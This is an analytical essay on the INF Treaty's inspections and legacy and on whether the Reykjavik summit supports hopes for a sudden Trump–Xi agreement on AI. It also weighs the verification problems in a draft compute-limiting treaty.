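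### Inspections

Ikle had predicted that the details of inspection would lead to a "highly refractory impasse". For decades Soviet governments had treated foreign inspectors as spies, so it was a reasonable guess, but it proved wrong. By the end of March 1987 inspection "any time and place" was on the table, and Gorbachev was ready to go further than the Americans. Inspection is reciprocal, and a right to enter any Soviet factory would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. The two sides settled on a narrower system, mostly confined to sites that each had declared. Article XI of the treaty and its protocols provided for:

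- baseline inspections, to check each side's declared numbers at the start;
- elimination inspections, at which each side watched the other destroy its missiles;
- close-out inspections of bases that no longer had any missiles;
- short-notice inspections of declared sites for thirteen years, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end;
- permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

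The Americans wanted to monitor the missile plant at Votkinsk because it built the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with one stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20.

### What the treaty destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Senate approved it on 27 May 1988, and it took effect on 1 June. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, and gave the two countries three years to destroy them. The figures below come from *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker.

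| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 (654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles) | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles) |
| Shorter-range | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) | 169 (Pershing IA) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in total, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than two for every American one. Gorbachev thought the trade worthwhile because the Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes.

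The treaty also did less than its reputation suggests. It left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and the missiles it covered made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the two arsenals. Each side could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles, and Gassert and colleagues cite a 1990 report that the United States was turning Pershing II warheads into bombs.

### Did Reykjavik make the treaty possible?

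An anniversary essay in the New Statesman calls the summit a springboard for the treaty, and good evidence supports this. Most of the terms were ready when Gorbachev dropped linkage four months later because of the concessions he had made in Reykjavik, and the Joint Chiefs and Thatcher had already approved them.

But most of those terms predated the summit. In November 1981 Reagan had publicly offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The 1987 treaty adopted that offer and added shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 already included eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Von Hippel also credits the mass protests in Western Europe and the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which pressured Reagan well before he met Gorbachev.

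Reykjavik may even have delayed the treaty. Thatcher had noticed that after the Geneva summit of 1985, Moscow seemed to link intermediate-range missiles to SDI less closely than it linked other issues. Two days after Reykjavik, she complained to a Soviet envoy that Gorbachev had brought back the link after already abandoning it.

Soviet economic strain is a weaker explanation than it first appears. It was one reason Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but Podvig, who lived through the period, doubts that money was the main motive and puts more weight on a feeling that the confrontation was getting out of control. A treaty covering 3 or 4 per cent of the warheads could not have saved much, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. The economy was also under strain in October 1986, when Gorbachev turned down a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles.

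Gorbachev changed his view of linkage between October and February. Yakovlev's reasons for dropping it came mostly from events after the summit, above all Iran-Contra. Still, Gorbachev had tested linkage thoroughly at Reykjavik. He had offered to give up all his strategic weapons in return for limits on SDI, and Reagan had refused, so there was little reason to think a smaller offer would work. The evidence suggests that an intermediate-range treaty was within reach without Reykjavik, but that the summit improved its terms and the failure there helped convince Gorbachev that he would have to sign it separately.

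### What lasted

Gorbachev hoped to follow up with a strategic treaty in 1988, while Reagan was still president. Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush eventually signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. Its limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles came directly from the overnight session in Reykjavik. The negotiators never settled the argument over missile defence. Instead, the Soviet Union declared that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

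SDI faded without a Soviet veto. Krepon reports that Gorbachev told Reagan in Washington in December 1987 to go ahead and deploy it if he wanted to, adding, "I think you're wasting money." Deep cuts in Soviet missiles weakened the case for a shield in space, Congress held down the budget, and Bush shifted the work to interceptors based on land and at sea. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia stayed in START but declared its 1993 successor, START II, void. START II had never entered into force. Donald Trump has since revived the idea of a national shield as the "Golden Dome".

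The INF Treaty lasted 32 years. In 2014, the American government publicly accused Russia of violating it, and according to Kieninger, Russia began deploying a banned cruise missile in 2017. The treaty's thirteen years of inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspectors were there to settle the dispute. The United States also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up its own land-based missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

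New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *A Reykjavik For Our Time* (Oppenheimer and Ruiz, 2026) notes that this left both arsenals without any numerical limit for the first time since May 1972. The world has roughly 12,200 warheads, still about 80 per cent below the 1986 peak. According to the White House, Trump urged Xi Jinping in September 2026 to join three-way nuclear talks with Russia, but the Chinese government's account of the meeting did not mention this.

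## The case for a sudden AI agreement, tested against Reykjavik

Soon after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, The Cipher Brief, an American outlet on national security, published an essay comparing Trump and Xi Jinping with Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Its author remembers the despondent faces of the earlier pair and hopes that Trump and Xi, who could meet three more times that year, will succeed with AI where Reagan and Gorbachev failed with nuclear weapons. The author fears that the world will otherwise drift into a new form of mutual assured destruction, with AI as the weapon.

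The essay bases this hope mostly on the leaders' personalities, arguing that Trump and Xi negotiate only with equals and that each tolerates the other's displays of toughness. This is weak evidence for an agreement on AI. The Chinese announcement quoted in the essay promises joint work on "the development and governance of AI" and doesn't mention weapons. The essay also calls Reagan and Gorbachev great friends, but they had met only once before Reykjavik.

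Other writers have used the summit in the same way for nuclear arms. In *Remembering Reykjavik*, Dvorkin (2017) offered the summit to Trump and Vladimir Putin as a lesson in what the leaders of supposedly implacable enemies can do when they take responsibility. Trump and Putin signed no nuclear treaty, and two and a half years later the United States left the INF Treaty.

### What the argument can support

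The Cipher Brief's author doesn't set the reasoning out step by step. A reconstruction that makes the best of it would run like this:

1. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, and American officials expected little from the meeting.
2. Their leaders still came close to a deal far beyond anything those officials had prepared.
3. So hostile positions and low expectations are weak evidence about what leaders will accept once they talk.
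4. The United States and China are rivals too, and analysts expect little from them on AI.
5. So analysts' low expectations are a poor reason to rule out a sudden AI deal.

The fourth step is accurate. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

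An example with invented numbers shows how much the third step adds to the argument. Suppose a sweeping deal is within reach at 100 summits out of 1,000. Experts predict failure at 855 of the 900 summits where no such deal is within reach, and also at 80 of the 100 where one is, because they can't see what the leaders privately want. A prediction of failure then lowers the chance that a deal is within reach from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent (80 out of 935). The argument is therefore right that the experts' pessimism hardly matters. But the chance was only 10 per cent before the experts made their prediction, and one famous summit doesn't justify a much higher starting estimate.

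Reykjavik therefore supports the claim that a sudden AI deal can happen, but it gives little reason to think that one is likely and none to think that it would last. Oppenheimer and Ruiz, who want a new Reykjavik for nuclear weapons, write that the summit shows only that breakthroughs become possible when someone risks a meeting without guarantees, not that leaders can produce them "on demand".

Robert Wright made a separate case in his newsletter, Nonzero, in early 2026, without mentioning Reykjavik. He argues that AI dangers such as engineered pathogens cross borders, so the United States will need China's help to control them. He thinks Trump could come to accept this because Trump has few fixed beliefs and cares a great deal about his approval rating. Wright's example is an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis that the administration began to wind down after it proved unpopular. He expects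 a frightening AI accident would have to come first, though perhaps not a very deadly one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They included no way to check that either country was doing so.

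In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Some news aggregators wrongly reported that the two leaders had signed an AI safety pact. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

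China and the US held their first round of AI talks in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then spent three days in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching announcements from both governments that they would hold another exchange on risks and benefits by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed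 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent made the boldest claim after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account by China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains no such pledge. Xi says there only that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

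A small discrepancy in September gives some reason to doubt a one-sided report of this sort. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese government still called it AI in its announcement a day later.

After two and a half years, the United States and China have a dialogue, an incident channel and perhaps a promise about military operations, but they have not agreed on any limits to the AI systems either may build. The negotiators at Reykjavik could work overnight because their governments had argued about warhead counts for years. Nobody has done that work for AI, so if Trump and Xi decided tomorrow to cap AI development, their officials would first have to decide what units to measure it in.

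### Whether the leaders want it enough

Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi sounds more worried, but he can call for human control without giving anything up until somebody asks him for a concession.

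Observers misjudged Reagan too, but his private remarks about abolishing nuclear weapons matched his public ones. No comparable reports suggest that Trump is privately alarmed about AI. The Cipher Brief article says he intuitively understands the danger of handing too much to AI, but it offers no evidence.

Wright answers that Trump doesn't need conviction if he has a political incentive. That may well be right, but it makes the case depend on an accident that hasn't happened, and Reykjavik doesn't help us estimate the chance of one. The same flexibility also makes a deal less likely to last. Chinese negotiators know that a president who reverses course for the sake of his approval rating can reverse it again.

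### The American lead as a second SDI

Reagan wouldn't trade away SDI, and an American president might likewise refuse to trade away the country's lead in AI. Bessent already talks about that lead much as Reagan talked about SDI, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

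The comparison with Reykjavik understates how hard an AI agreement would be. Restricting SDI to the laboratory would have required the United States to give up only the hope of a missile shield, whereas its lead in AI already exists and earns money. Reagan could also offer to scrap every missile and keep SDI, because the missiles and the shield were separate technologies. A limit on powerful AI would restrict the same technology in which the United States wants to stay ahead.

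A freeze would not solve this, because it would lock in the American lead and give China the same reason to refuse that Gorbachev had. China could also copy Gorbachev's use of linkage and reject any limit on AI until the United States relaxes its chip controls. The two governments have made that bargain easier to propose by holding the first AI talks inside the trade negotiations.

So far, though, neither side has let the chip dispute block the smaller agreements. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that big differences over chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen talks, but the incident channel went ahead anyway. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Gorbachev took four and a half months after Reykjavik to separate the issues he could settle from the one he couldn't. Washington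 and Beijing seem to have kept such issues separate from the start, which favours narrow deals but doesn't make a sweeping one more likely.

### Checking an AI agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that shows what a sweeping deal would involve. MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they know how to do it safely. Under the draft, inspectors would count chips rather than AI models, which are hard to count because they are files that anyone can copy.

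The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². The leading models of 2023 are thought to have exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022, would have to keep it at declared sites open to monitoring.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned level. A cheat with 1,600 hidden chips, which would fit in one warehouse, would need about 18 days. Inspectors therefore have to find secret stocks of a thousand or so chips among the millions already sold.

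Inspectors under the INF Treaty had an easier task, since any banned missile they found was proof of cheating. MIRI's draft lets people keep using chips for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to know what each cluster is computing. The draft also bans research towards superintelligence, and detecting that research would require methods such as interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

None of this would necessarily stop two leaders from agreeing in principle. Reagan and Gorbachev accepted abolition without discussing verification, and their officials later settled the INF inspections despite Ikle's pessimism. MIRI itself thinks its plan is technically feasible and that only the political will is missing. But by 1987 both superpowers had spent fifteen years counting each other's missile silos by satellite. Governments have no such experience with data centres, so an AI deal reached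 in a weekend would probably have to wait until inspectors were ready, and suspicion would grow in the meantime.

The smaller agreements avoid the problem in different ways. An incident channel needs no inspectors, because if a country fails to report an accident, the situation is no worse than it was before the agreement. There is no obvious way to inspect a promise to keep humans in military decisions, because outsiders can't tell whether an officer approved a strike or the software would have gone ahead without one.

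### Companies and a moving target

Reagan and Gorbachev offered to scrap missiles that their governments owned. In the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI, so a president who promised to stop their work would need the legal power to do it, and the companies could fight the decision in court and in Congress.

The objection that private companies build AI is weaker than it looks. Private contractors built American missiles too, and one of them owned the plant at Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors watched the gate. The US government already restricts what chip companies can sell to China. Wright adds that Trump, in his second term, no longer needs campaign money from Silicon Valley, and that a bad enough scare could make the companies want some regulation. The main difference is that the government was a missile maker's only customer and could stop buying, while AI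 companies have many other customers.

The pace of change is a harder objection to answer. A missile that flies 600 kilometres today will fly about as far in ten years, so a treaty can set a range limit and leave it unchanged, but a limit on computing power goes out of date as programmers learn to get the same results with less computing. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), after four years a run at the legal limit would match one 81 times larger at the start. MIRI wants to ban some research partly for this reason, and it admits that new methods could still weaken the agreement.

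A new technology may make governments more willing to propose radical agreements, because nobody has yet built a career or an industry around the old arrangements. But it also gives the country that is behind more reason to keep developing it. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was behind and working on its own bomb, refused.

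### China's view of arms control

China is the country that is behind in this case, and it has resisted arms control on similar grounds. It has about 600 nuclear warheads and, as Oppenheimer and Ruiz explain, says the two largest arsenals must shrink before it will join any limits. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, a broader linkage than Gorbachev's. During the Beijing summit its foreign ministry warned that mishandling Taiwan would put the whole relationship in "great jeopardy", so a dispute over the island could also end the AI talks.

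Chinese officials at least ask for rules on AI. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss worldwide standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel but welcomed direct talks with Washington. Neither statement commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

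The Soviet Union eventually let inspectors in, but under a new leader who wanted to end the arms race. China has had the same leader, Xi, since 2012, and Bessent thinks it has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is building its own supply. That suggests China is more likely preparing for a long AI race than trying to leave it.

### One summit among many

The argument from Reykjavik also relies on an unusual meeting. In May 1960 Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev met in Paris with the leaders of Britain and France, amid hopes of progress on a nuclear test ban. Two weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the conference collapsed before the real talks began. The first test ban treaty came three years later and still allowed tests underground.

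The Daniloff dispute could have prevented the Reykjavik summit in the same way, but both leaders wanted the meeting enough to settle it. Shenzhen followed that pattern. Bessent said that Trump and Xi did not discuss spying allegations connected with Nvidia.

Trump's summit with Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, in Hanoi in February 2019 was a gamble that failed. The two leaders tried to settle in person what their officials had not, and left early without an agreement on nuclear weapons or sanctions. Reykjavik failed in the same way, because Reagan and Gorbachev signed nothing there.

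One case is enough to prove that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens means counting the failures too, and the leaders who met in Paris, Reykjavik and Hanoi all went home without a sweeping deal. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and the analysts who expected no sweeping AI agreement have been right each time. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main unfinished business, though Gorbachev's letter of September 1986 had also proposed a modest agenda before Reykjavik.
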